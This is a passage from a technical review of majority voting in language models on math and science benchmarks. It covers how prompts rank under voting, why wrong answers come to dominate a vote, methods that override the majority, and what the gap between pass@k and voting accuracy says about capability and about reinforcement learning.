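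DeepSeek measured 72.6% for the same model without any examples, so even the best of these prompts left it well below its normal level. Ge and colleagues used greedy decoding and a plain "Question" and "Answer" template. With the problem alone, the model's responses contained an average of 414 reflections, phrases such as "Wait" that introduce a second look. With five examples, the average was 2.6. The high count without examples suggests that the model was repeating itself, and the examples probably helped by stopping the repetition. The result shows that a prompt can make up for a bad set-up, but it is weak evidence of how much a prompt adds to a good one. A prompt could also lower scores. The 8B Llama model distilled from R1 fell from 36.7% to 3.3% on AIME when the prompt included the phrase.

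### Eight prompting strategies under a vote

All of these studies compare prompts by single answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling*, asked which prompt is best when the model gets many samples. (This is a different team from the one that introduced G-Pass@k.)

They tested six models: Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA-3-8B, GLM-4-9B, Phi-3.5-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. The six benchmarks were GSM8K, a version of it with larger numbers called GSM-Hard, MATH-500, and high-school biology, chemistry and physics questions from MMLU. There were eight prompting strategies:

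- Direct prompting gives the question with no instructions, so the model is free to reason.
- CoT adds "Let's think step by step".
- Least-to-most prompting breaks the question into smaller ones.
- Step-back prompting first asks for the principles involved.
- Analogous prompting first asks for a similar problem and its solution.
- Tree-of-thoughts explores several lines of reasoning and picks one.
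- Self-refine has the model criticise and revise its answer.
- Multi-agent debate has three copies of the model discuss the question.

The first five are single prompts, so Liu and colleagues could sample each N times and take a majority vote. For the other three, N was the number of rounds or lines of reasoning. They ran every test five times and averaged the results.

The more elaborate strategies often scored highest when N was small. As N grew, simple CoT overtook them, and at large N it had the highest average score across the benchmarks for all six models. It also usually scored highest when the team compared strategies at equal cost.

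The lead was small, however. Liu and colleagues estimated each prompt's score with unlimited votes:

| Model | CoT | Least-to-most | Step-back | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 86.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 71.3% | 71.0% | 68.0% | 70.2% |
| GLM-4-9B | 83.1% | 82.1% | 81.9% | 80.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.4% | 80.5% | 79.3% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 91.3% | 90.9% | 90.8% | 91.0% |
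| GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 89.9% | 89.5% | 89.9% |

CoT's advantage over the next-best prompt was between 0.1 and 1.0 points. A user who chose least-to-most prompting would have lost very little.

About 80% of the results for individual models and benchmarks fitted the trend, but there were exceptions. For LLaMA-3-8B on GSM8K, least-to-most prompting was best with one sample, CoT with 3 to 10, and step-back prompting with 20 to 1,000. On AIME 2024, the only benchmark tested at that level, direct prompting gradually took the lead for Qwen2.5-7B. The safer conclusion is that simple prompts do well under voting, whether or not they include the chain-of-thought phrase.

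### How a worse single answer can win the vote

Liu and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a GSM8K question that has three possible answers. With step-back prompting, the right answer has a probability of 64% and the wrong ones have 35% and 1%. With CoT, the probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%.

Write p₁ for the probability of the right answer, and p₂ and p₃ for the others. With three votes and random tie-breaks, the right answer's chance of winning is

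P₃ = 3p₁² − 2p₁³ + 2p₁p₂p₃

With five votes, it wins if it gets at least three. If it gets two and the wrong answers split the others two to one, it wins half the time:

P₅ = 6p₁⁵ − 15p₁⁴ + 10p₁³ + 15p₁²p₂p₃(p₂ + p₃)

The last term in each formula comes from the ties. It is tiny for step-back prompting, because the second wrong answer almost never appears.

| Votes | Step-back: 64, 35, 1 | CoT: 60, 20, 20 |
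|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 76.9% |

At five votes, ties add 8.6 points to the CoT score and only 0.8 to the step-back score. This difference more than makes up for CoT's lower chance of producing at least three correct votes.

Both prompts approach 100% accuracy on this question as votes are added, because the right answer is the most likely one under each, but CoT takes fewer votes. By the bound from Nguyen and colleagues, 35 votes are enough to bring the error down to 5% with CoT, and 69 are enough with step-back prompting.

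A reversal can also be permanent. In another of Liu and colleagues' illustrations, least-to-most prompting gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time. CoT gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 20% of the time. Least-to-most prompting is better for a single attempt, but as the number of samples grows, its voting accuracy tends to zero while that of CoT tends to 100%.

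Liu and colleagues found that CoT usually spread its errors more evenly than the other prompts did. They suggest that elaborate instructions narrow the model's search, so it makes the same mistakes more often, though this is speculative. The difference between prompts was far from universal. For Qwen2.5-7B, they compared CoT with each of the other four voting prompts on each question, using a criterion based on the margin and variance of the vote. The criterion favoured CoT at large N in 2,375 comparisons and the other prompt in 1,574.

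### Giving voters different prompts

If prompts lead to different mistakes, using several in the same vote might help. With an equal number of samples from each prompt, the vote converges to the answer with the highest average probability across the prompts.

Suppose that two prompts each give the right answer to a problem 40% of the time. The first also gives wrong answer A 50% of the time, and the second gives wrong answer B 50% of the time. With enough samples, voting with either prompt alone picks the wrong answer. If half the samples come from each prompt, the right answer still gets 40% of the votes, but A and B get only 25% each, so the vote picks the right answer.

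But mixing prompts can also make the vote worse. If the original prompt gives the right answer 45% of the time and the wrong answer A 35% of the time, the right answer wins when that prompt is used alone. If half the samples come from a weaker prompt that gives the right answer 25% of the time and A 60% of the time, the averages become 35% and 47.5%, and A wins.

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize (AIMO 3), which had 50 olympiad-level problems. The main model, gpt-oss-120b, made up to eight attempts at each problem and could run code. The system stopped early if four attempts agreed, and gave more weight to attempts in which the model's token choices were less uncertain. The score was therefore not a plain maj@8, but these features stayed the same when the prompts changed.

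The original prompt told the model to plan, work step by step, and check its work. The three alternatives told it to try small cases first, work backwards from the constraints, or classify the problem and apply a standard technique.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Runs | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original | 21 | 39.3 on average |
| Five original, one of each alternative | 1 | 40 |
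| Three original, two small cases, two backwards, one classify | 1 | 40 |
| Two of each | 1 | 38 |
| Eight small cases | 1 | 37 |
| Eight backwards | 1 | 39 |
| Eight classify | 1 | 36 |

The three mixtures averaged 39.3, the same as the original prompt. These data don't support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity leads to worse performance. The original prompt's score had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems between runs, and all three mixtures were within that distance of its average. A large benefit from mixing is unlikely given these results, but the experiment could not reliably detect a gain or loss of one problem. Detecting a one-problem difference at two standard errors would take about 26 runs of a mixture, compared against the 21 baseline runs.

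The paper's explanation is that sampling at a temperature of 1 already makes the errors independent, leaving nothing for different prompts to improve. Its evidence is a set of 19 estimates of the correlation between attempts, all of them negative. These estimates contain no information about the model. If v of N attempts at a problem are correct and p̂ = v/N, the paper's formula is

ρ̂ = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

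Substituting v/N for p̂ reduces this to −1/(N − 1), whatever v is. Eight attempts always give −0.143 and three always give −0.5, which are the values in the paper. Estimating a correlation requires information beyond the single problem, such as the average accuracy over many problems. Even that estimate would not show how much mixing prompts helps, because the benefit depends on whether different prompts tend to produce different wrong answers, and a record of which attempts were correct doesn't show that.

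Changing the model made a much clearer difference. With the same eight attempts, the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 35, 28 and 30 problems in three runs, an average of 31.0, which is 8 fewer than gpt-oss-120b. None of the mixtures differed from the baseline by more than 1.3 problems.

### Choosing a prompt for a vote

Single-sample accuracy is the right measure for ranking prompts when a user will ask once, but for a system that votes, the ranking should use maj@k with k set to the number of votes the system will take. In Liu and colleagues' example, an evaluator who tested with three votes would still choose the wrong prompt for a system that takes five.

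The evaluator doesn't need a separate experiment for every k, because stored answers can be reused. Liu and colleagues used 40 samples per question to predict LLaMA-3-8B's results on GSM8K and correctly identified the best of the five voting prompts at all 11 numbers of votes they checked, from 1 to 1,000.

Their prediction formula can be inaccurate on close questions because it treats the votes for the right answer and the votes for its strongest rival as independent. Each vote for one is a vote the other didn't get, so the difference between the two counts varies more than the formula assumes. For the step-back prompt in the example, the formula gives an accuracy of 92% with 11 votes, while a normal approximation with the correct variance gives about 84%. The error on GSM8K as a whole was below one point with ten or more votes, presumably because most of its questions are not close. On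 harder contests, it is safer to count votes in subsets of the stored answers.

An evaluator who tries many prompts may also choose one that scored well by luck. In Nitarach's experiments, one alternative prompt told the model to write code first. With it, the model solved 41 problems in the first run, more than with any other alternative. Two further runs scored 38 and 34, which brought the average down to 37.7, below the original prompt's score. An evaluator who picks the prompt with the highest score should test it again, preferably on new problems, before attributing the difference to the prompt.

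## When the most common answer is wrong

Majority voting tends to fail on problems where the model's most probable answer is wrong.

### Why errors concentrate

Many solutions can reach the same wrong answer by making the same mistake. A model may misread the question the same way each time, take a tempting shortcut or skip a case. For example, one contest-style problem is to count the integers n for which (n² − 5n + 5)^(n² − 11n + 30) equals 1. The power equals 1 when the exponent is 0, which gives n = 5 and 6, and when the base is 1, which gives n = 1 and 4. It also equals 1 when the base is −1 and the exponent is even, which gives n = 2 and 3. The answer is 6, but a solution that misses the last case gives 4.

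Substituting 1, 4, 5 and 6 back into the expression confirms all four, so an ordinary check doesn't expose the mistake. Arithmetic slips lead to many different answers, but every solution whose only error is the missing case gives 4. If half the samples skip the case, 35% include it and the rest make scattered errors, a majority vote over many samples will return 4.

In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) sampled 24 solutions to each GSM8K question from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each set of 24 contained only 2.3 different final answers on average.

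Samples can agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether wrong answers match more often than they would under independent sampling. They gave five open models problems from AIME and GPQA Diamond and sampled four batches of 32 answers per problem. For each batch with a wrong majority, they estimated the model's answer distribution from the other three batches and simulated independent votes from it. Agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer, was 100% to 106% as high in the simulated wrong majorities as in the real ones, and the small excess came from estimating each distribution from so few batches. A stable preference for particular wrong answers was therefore enough to explain the wrong majorities.

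For three GPT-4.1 models, the same simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA but only 59% to 78% on AIME. The data come from Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), for which 53 participants in a graduate course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples at a time. Answers pooled from several prompts are usually more spread out than answers from any one prompt, so the simulation would understate the agreement within a batch. Zhang and colleagues could not separate this effect from a real difference between the models. The prompts are the more likely explanation, because samples are independent once the prompt is fixed.

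### How often it happens

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared a single sample with a 64-sample vote on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on other questions were larger.

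These percentages count losses of any size, including a fall from 2% to zero. They also follow almost directly from the models' low accuracy. Qwen's most common answer was wrong on 125 questions, and voting lowered its accuracy on 112.

Neither percentage applies directly to competition mathematics. GPQA consists of four-option science questions. Both models are small and don't reason at length, and Llama barely beats the 25% expected from random guessing.

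The GPT-4.1 data allow a comparison with mathematics, since they also cover 196 AIME problems from 1983 to 2025. The last column gives the accuracy of the votes with the highest agreement, roughly the top fifth:

| Model | Test | Single sample | 50-sample vote | Votes with highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | AIME | 12.3% | 16.7% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | AIME | 16.3% | 22.9% | 59% |
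| GPT-4.1-mini | AIME | 26.0% | 30.6% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, CoT prompt | AIME | 37.5% | 44.2% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 47.4% | 48.0% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPQA | 38.5% | 40.2% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPQA | 49.2% | 51.6% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, CoT prompt | GPQA | 55.0% | 58.1% | 83% |

Voting raised overall accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points on AIME and 1 to 3 on GPQA, although the most common answer on AIME was wrong more often than right for every model. Voting lowered accuracy most on the hardest GPQA questions. On the hardest fifth of questions for GPT-4.1-nano, a single sample was right about 13% of the time, and voting reduced this by 9 points.

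The open models' AIME results are less useful. Four of the five scored between 1% and 5% with a single sample, while Hariri, Chen and colleagues measured 83% for a similar model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on recent contests. The set-up probably cut off or misread most of the four models' answers. The fifth model, Qwen3.5-122B, improved from 22.2% to 26.6% with voting.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* gives a better estimate for models that reason at length. It covers gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (R1-8B), on 30 problems from each of five contests held in 2025 and 2026. A 16-sample vote was wrong in 21.6% of cases, and at least one sample had the right answer in 43% of those. Even a perfect method for choosing among the samples would therefore have raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 87.7%.

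### Agreement as a warning sign

A user without the answer key can still see how strongly the samples agree. On AIME, the GPT-4.1 votes with the highest agreement were about two to two and a half times as likely to be right as votes in general, but many were still wrong. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer all 50 times in about half of its batches, and 41% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

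Agreement separates right votes from wrong ones better on AIME than on GPQA. If we pick a right vote and a wrong vote at random, the right one has the higher agreement 74% to 85% of the time on AIME, depending on the model, and 61% to 68% of the time on GPQA. This difference makes sense, because wrong answers are less likely to match when a question has 999 possible wrong answers, as on AIME, than when it has three, as on GPQA.

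A model whose samples agree more also isn't necessarily more accurate. Ding found that average agreement on GPQA was 89% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for GPT-4.1-mini, but GPT-4.1's majority votes were slightly less accurate. Answer extraction may explain some of the failures on AIME, where Ding reports that high-agreement errors often involved unreadable answers or no stable wrong number.

For Bahuguna's smaller models, agreement among samples was a poor guide to accuracy. When at least 75% of samples agreed, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% when fewer than half agreed. For Llama, the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%. Bahuguna treats this reversal as an unexplained failure, but Llama's high-agreement group had only 35 questions, and one more right answer would have eliminated it. Agreement told us little about Llama's accuracy, but there is too little data to conclude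 that it was misleading.

### Confidence in the tokens

A model's token probabilities might show which samples to trust. Bahuguna first tried average entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The solutions averaged about 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so average entropy mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

Bahuguna then compared the probability of the answer token, the chosen letter, with that of the next-best option. Qwen almost always gave the chosen letter a far higher probability. Even in samples whose answer differed from the majority's, the chosen letter was typically at least 780 million times as probable as the next-best. The model's reasoning has usually determined the letter before the model writes it. The answer-token probability therefore shows that the letter follows from the reasoning, and it can be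 just as high when the reasoning is flawed.

Across the whole test, 82.0% of correct samples were very confident, compared with 76.2% of incorrect ones. But Bahuguna found no detectable difference between correct and incorrect samples for the same question. A vote chooses between answers to one question, so confidence would have to differ within that question to help. This result comes from one small model on GPQA, so it may not hold for long mathematical solutions.

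Asking the model to rate its confidence didn't work much better. Ding had GPT-4.1-mini do this on a scale from 0 to 100 for 50 AIME problems. The program could read the ratings for only three problems, and those ratings averaged 92 even though the model got most AIME problems wrong.

### Choosing a different answer from the samples

A method that replaces the majority answer can rescue a wrong answer or spoil a right one. It can also replace one wrong answer with another, which doesn't affect the score. The change in accuracy is

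(answers rescued − answers spoiled) / number of problems

When the vote is usually right, there are few wrong answers to correct and many right ones that a correction method could change by mistake. In one of the GSM8K tests by Cai and colleagues, the vote was right on 94.5% of 1,319 questions. The right answer came second on 36 questions. On 680 others, it came first and a wrong answer came second. A method that corrected half of the 36 would gain nothing overall if it also switched away from the right answer on 2.6% of the 680.

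In *PoTRE* (2026), a model reads the solutions of four agents and writes a final answer. The model recovered the right answer in 22% to 41% of the cases where wrong answers had outvoted it. Plain voting scores zero on those cases by definition, and the recovery rate leaves out the cases where the majority was right, so judging the method also requires counting how many correct majority answers it would replace with wrong ones.

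Another approach is to train a program to rank the candidate answers. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, using questions with known answers. The ranker's inputs include each answer's length, its number of votes relative to the leading answer's, and how similar the solutions that reached it are, but no check of the mathematics. With 99 samples from Llama-3.1-8B, the ranker's accuracy on MATH-500 was 3.6% higher than majority voting's in relative terms. That is about two percentage points if majority voting scored close to the 51.6% that Cai and colleagues measured for the same model with 24 samples. Rankers trained on general-knowledge questions did much worse on MATH-500.

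### Asking the model to think again

Cai and colleagues tried many ways of having a model reconsider its own answers. These results are for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K:

| Method | Rescued | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer from a self-review | 0 | 46 |
| Judge summaries of competing answers in pairs | 1 | 6 |
| Replace the vote with new solutions, each guided by one reading of the question | 6 | 176 |
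| Replace the vote with new solutions written after comparing two readings | 16 | 131 |
| Add new evidence to the original vote (ARBITER) | 9 | 5 |

ARBITER keeps the majority answer unless new solutions give enough support to the runner-up. It calculates

S = ln[(b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)] + r_f · ln[(f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)] + r_g · ln[(g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1)]

and switches to the runner-up if S is above zero. The subscript 1 marks the leading answer and 2 the runner-up. The b terms count the original 24 votes. The f terms count 24 new solutions in which the model first states what the question asks, and the g terms count about four more, each guided by one reading of the question. The weights r_f and r_g are the shares of new solutions that end at either of the two answers.

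In one case, the original vote favoured a wrong answer over the right one by 18 to 4. The first set of new solutions favoured the right answer by 13 to 8, and the guided set favoured it by 4 to 0. With both weights set to 1, S is −1.34 + 0.44 + 1.61 = 0.72, so the method switches to the right answer.

Across three models and three tests, ARBITER corrected 78 wrong majority answers and replaced 35 correct ones with wrong ones, a net gain of 43 on 6,267 questions, or 0.7 percentage points. On MATH-500 it corrected 28 and made 12 wrong, with nearly all of the net gain coming from Llama-3.1-8B. ARBITER more than doubles the number of solutions per question, but on GSM8K, plain voting with 56 samples, which takes a similar amount of computation, did no better than with 24. The gain therefore probably came from how ARBITER used the extra solutions.

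### Programs and second models

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* compares several sources of new answers under one rule. After the 16-sample vote, each source supplies eight more answers, and the system changes the result only if enough of them agree on a different answer. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Source of the eight new answers | 5 must agree | 6 must agree | 7 must agree | All 8 must agree |
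|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning by the same model | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs written by the same model | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| A more accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

When the original vote was wrong, more reasoning rarely changed the result. In 31% of these cases, at least five of the eight new solutions repeated the same wrong answer. In another 60%, the new answers were too divided to change the result.

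Programs repeated the wrong answer only 11% of the time. When at least six programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no right answers wrong. With a threshold of five, they corrected 2.8 and made 0.7 wrong. A program can avoid some mistakes by trying every possibility. In the integer problem above, a program that tests every n from −100 to 100 finds all six solutions without separating the cases. But it can't correct a misreading, because it follows the model's interpretation of the question.

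In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, running the model's programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict their output never changed the vote. This suggests that running the code matters, though the gain came from only five distinct questions.

A more accurate second model corrected the most answers, but using that model alone worked about as well. Using Qwen3-30B as the second model, with a threshold of five, raised the accuracy of R1-8B's vote from 69.6% to 83.6%. A vote among Qwen3-30B's eight answers alone was right 84.0% of the time. Adding Qwen3-30B's answers to gpt-oss-20b's vote gave an accuracy of about 86%, but the advantage over Qwen3-30B alone was within the margin of error.

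### What high agreement says about correctness

High agreement in a large sample is good evidence that the model's most probable answer has won the vote. If 40 of 50 samples agree, another 50 from the same set-up will almost certainly have the same most common answer, whether or not it is right. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) reports this pattern in workflow planning, not mathematics. On 24 of 25 tasks where the vote failed, a repeat run of Qwen3.5-9B chose the same wrong plan.

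Changing the set-up is a stronger test. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of GPT-4.1-mini batches on the same AIME problems, mostly from different course participants. Even when at least 84% of the first batch agreed, the second batch had a different most common answer 78% of the time. Such a large lead would almost never reverse by chance, so most of the reversals must come from differences in the prompts or in how the programs read the answers. If an answer changes when the prompt is reworded, a user has good reason to doubt it.

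An answer that persists after the change can still be wrong. On 28% of the GPQA questions that Ding examined for GPT-4.1, every participant who tested the question got a high-agreement wrong answer. Different models can also make the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as expected by chance. Ding suspects that the answer key is wrong for a minority of the questions, which may explain some of these apparent mistakes.

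The reliability of an agreed answer also depends on how hard the problems are for the model. Suppose at least 80% of samples agree on 90% of the problems where the most probable answer is right, and on 30% of those where it is wrong. If the most probable answer is right on 95% of a test, then 98% of the high-agreement answers are right. If it is right on only 30% of a harder test, 56% of them are. Before treating agreement as a probability of being correct, a user therefore has to measure how often answers with a given level of agreement are right on problems of similar difficulty with known answers.

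## Whether the gap shows hidden capability or luck

The argument that a voting gain reveals hidden capability goes like this:

1. Every answer in the vote comes from the model, and counting answers adds no mathematics.
2. Given enough samples, an answer that beats every other answer does not win by chance.
3. So if voting solves a problem that single attempts usually get wrong, the single-sample score understates what an evaluator can elicit.

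Bay and Yearick analysed a log of 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, at each MATH-500 problem. On average, 27% of its attempts were right. The most common answer was right on 45% of the problems, and at least one attempt was right on 88%. By this argument, the model can solve 45% of the problems, but if any correct attempt counts, it can solve 88%.

### What counting adds

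The program that counts the votes does no mathematics, but it can still raise the score by ignoring unfinished and unreadable answers, as it may have done for gpt-oss-20b at high effort. A longer token limit or a clearer prompt might produce the same gain without a vote.

The answer format can also help. An answer of 13/4 to an AIME problem must be wrong, since every AIME answer is an integer. An evaluator who throws out fractions before counting votes is using that fact about the contest. If the prompt states the same fact, a single attempt benefits too.

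Voting also compares independent attempts, which no single attempt does. But the comparison requires no knowledge of mathematics, and its information comes from the model. So the premise that counting adds no mathematics is sound, apart from the help with formatting.

### Ways to win the vote without solving the problem

A large vote removes nearly all the luck of individual samples, because its winner is almost always the model's most probable answer. That answer can still be right for reasons other than a good solution.

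One source of luck is habit. A model that writes 2 whenever it gets stuck will be right on the problems whose answer is 2. On AIME, a fixed guess would be right about once in 1,000 problems if the answers were evenly spread. It would do better on MATH, where many answers are small whole numbers, and would be right about a quarter of the time on a four-option test.

Memorization can also produce a gap. Suppose a model partly memorized a problem's answer in training, so it gives the right number 30% of the time and spreads its other responses over many wrong numbers. Voting turns that 30% into nearly 100%, although the model hasn't solved the problem. The best protection against this is to test on new contests. Voting added 12 to 17 points to gpt-oss-20b's scores on five recent contests, three of which took place after the model's release, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of that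 gain.

Faulty reasoning can also lead to the right answer consistently. A model might check a few small cases, assume that the pattern continues, and get the right answer. If most samples take the same shortcut, voting can't distinguish the shortcut from a full solution. The Minerva team's check of right answers on MATH suggests that this is uncommon on average but a bigger problem at the hardest level.

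With these exceptions, the argument works for problems where the right answer is the most common one, but not for a whole test, because voting lowers accuracy on problems where a wrong answer is the most common. The 18-point gain in the MATH-500 log is therefore the net of gains on some problems and losses on others.

### Coverage as a higher estimate

If a single sample understates ability, a vote might understate it too. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues made the best-known early case for looking at coverage in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They took 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of 128 MATH problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They also tried to pick the right answer by majority vote, with a learned scoring model, and by a vote weighted by the model's scores. Over the same range, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose from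 40.5% to 41.4%.

Rare correct solutions raise coverage but hardly ever change the most common answer. The 57-point gap could mean that the model can solve nearly every problem but can't identify which of its solutions are right. It could also mean that 10,000 attempts are enough to get many answers right by luck.

Results from a weaker model make luck seem a more likely explanation for the gap. Pythia-160M, a research model with about a fiftieth as many parameters as Llama-3-8B, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000.

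### What guessing can do

On AIME, a program that guesses uniformly at random hits the right answer at least once in k tries with probability

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^k

In a vote, each of the 1,000 integers has the same chance of winning, however many votes there are, if the evaluator breaks ties at random. The results for a single problem are:

| Guesses | At least one is right | The right answer wins the vote |
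|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| 256 | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

Blind guessing on 30 AIME problems would be expected to solve 19 under pass@1000 and 0.03 under majority voting.

Models rarely guess so blindly. If a model can narrow an answer down to 20 equally plausible integers, 64 guesses will include the right one 96% of the time, while a majority vote among them will be right only 5% of the time. A model can therefore reach high coverage with a rough idea of the answer.

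Guessing could explain Pythia's 57%. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 10,000 attempts. Guessing small whole numbers at random would do at least that well on many MATH problems.

The chance that a particular right answer came from sound reasoning depends on how common sound reasoning is. Suppose that a share s of the attempts reason soundly and end at the right answer with probability α, while the rest end there with probability β. Among the attempts with right answers, the share with sound reasoning is

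sα / [sα + (1 − s)β]

If 1% of attempts use sound reasoning, 90% of those reach the right answer, and the other 99% of attempts are uniform random guesses among 1,000 integers, then about 90% of the right answers come from sound reasoning. That share falls to about 15% if the guesses are among only 20 plausible integers that include the right answer.

### Reading the solutions behind rare right answers

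Reading the solutions is the most direct way to separate ability from luck. Brown and colleagues graded 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached the official answer to a GSM8K problem, and judged 96 sound. They took 15 of the 105 from problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time. Of these, 11 were sound, one was not, and the other three matched an official answer that was itself wrong.

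Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked solutions to problems that a model answered correctly at least once but less than 5% of the time. A base model had 25 such problems on GSM8K and gave at least one sound solution to 24 of them. On AIME 2024 it had seven such problems and gave a sound solution to five. A sixth was ambiguous because the solution skipped steps.

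In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about base models. They proposed a stricter version of pass@k, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one sample has both the right answer and correct reasoning. An 8B model judged each solution several times, and the team checked some of its verdicts by hand. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on pass@k as the number of samples grew, but it stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 samples. They found that the base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning.

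These findings conflict somewhat, because both teams gave credit for a problem if even one solution was sound. However, Yue and colleagues' AIME result is based on six problems. Wen and colleagues used an imperfect judge and required complete reasoning, which may have counted against short solutions. On MATH-500 and the 2023 AMC, the base model solved most problems within a few attempts even under the stricter score. Wen and colleagues could not tell whether these problems were easy for the model or had been in its training data.

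The checks suggest that rare right answers on word problems usually reflect some ability. But when a model is sampled hundreds of times on AIME, a substantial part of its coverage is probably luck.

### What reinforcement learning does to the gap

If a vote reveals real ability, training might let the model use that ability in a single attempt. In the usual form of reinforcement learning (RL) for mathematics, the model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

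Suppose RL only concentrated each answer distribution on its most common answer. A single sample would then give the answer that a majority vote over many samples gave before. Single-sample accuracy would rise to the old long-run maj@k, long-run maj@k would stay the same, and coverage would fall.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), by contrast, reports that RL raised the 7B model's maj@k on GSM8K and MATH but not its pass@k. Some of the rise in maj@k could come from close votes settling with fewer samples. The rest must come from the right answer becoming the most common one on additional problems, which concentration alone would not do. The paper attributes the improvement to promoting right answers that were already among the model's top candidates, rather than to better fundamental capabilities.

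Yue and colleagues extended this test to many models and found that RL could reduce coverage. The trained models solved more problems with one sample, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva team's undergraduate science problems, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 samples. In one training run, single-sample accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model's coverage is an upper bound on what this training can achieve.

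*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) disagreed, reporting that RL improved coverage on AIME and on programming problems for 7B and 14B models. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), RL's advantage on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3 points at 8 samples to 1.2 points at 128, which the paper attributes to AIME's small range of answers. Blind guessing would find the correct answer to a problem within 128 tries about 12% of the time. But the gap would also shrink if few problems were left for either model to solve. On one set of programming problems, where guessing is much harder, RL still added 5 points at 128 samples.

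*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested whether the reported reversals were larger than chance would produce. Yang evaluated nine public RL models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. Only one reversal passed the test, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of models tested. The token limits also distorted the comparison. At 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 31% of one starting model's responses and 12% of its RL version's, which made the RL version look better.

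Yang then ran four RL models and their starting models on 1,060 competition problems that were not in the training set of DeepScaleR, one of the four. Each model made 128 attempts per problem with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The table gives the change from the starting model in percentage points:

| RL model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
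| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The two 1.5B models had statistically significant losses, but neither 7B model did. RL can therefore reduce coverage, but it doesn't always, and the reduction is much smaller than the gain in single-sample accuracy.

The losses came from a small minority of problems. The 1.5B starting model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Across the models, 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve collapsed like the second problem. On these, the trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, often one that was already the starting model's most common. For most of these problems, letting the trained model continue from as much as 4,096 tokens of a correct solution didn't help.

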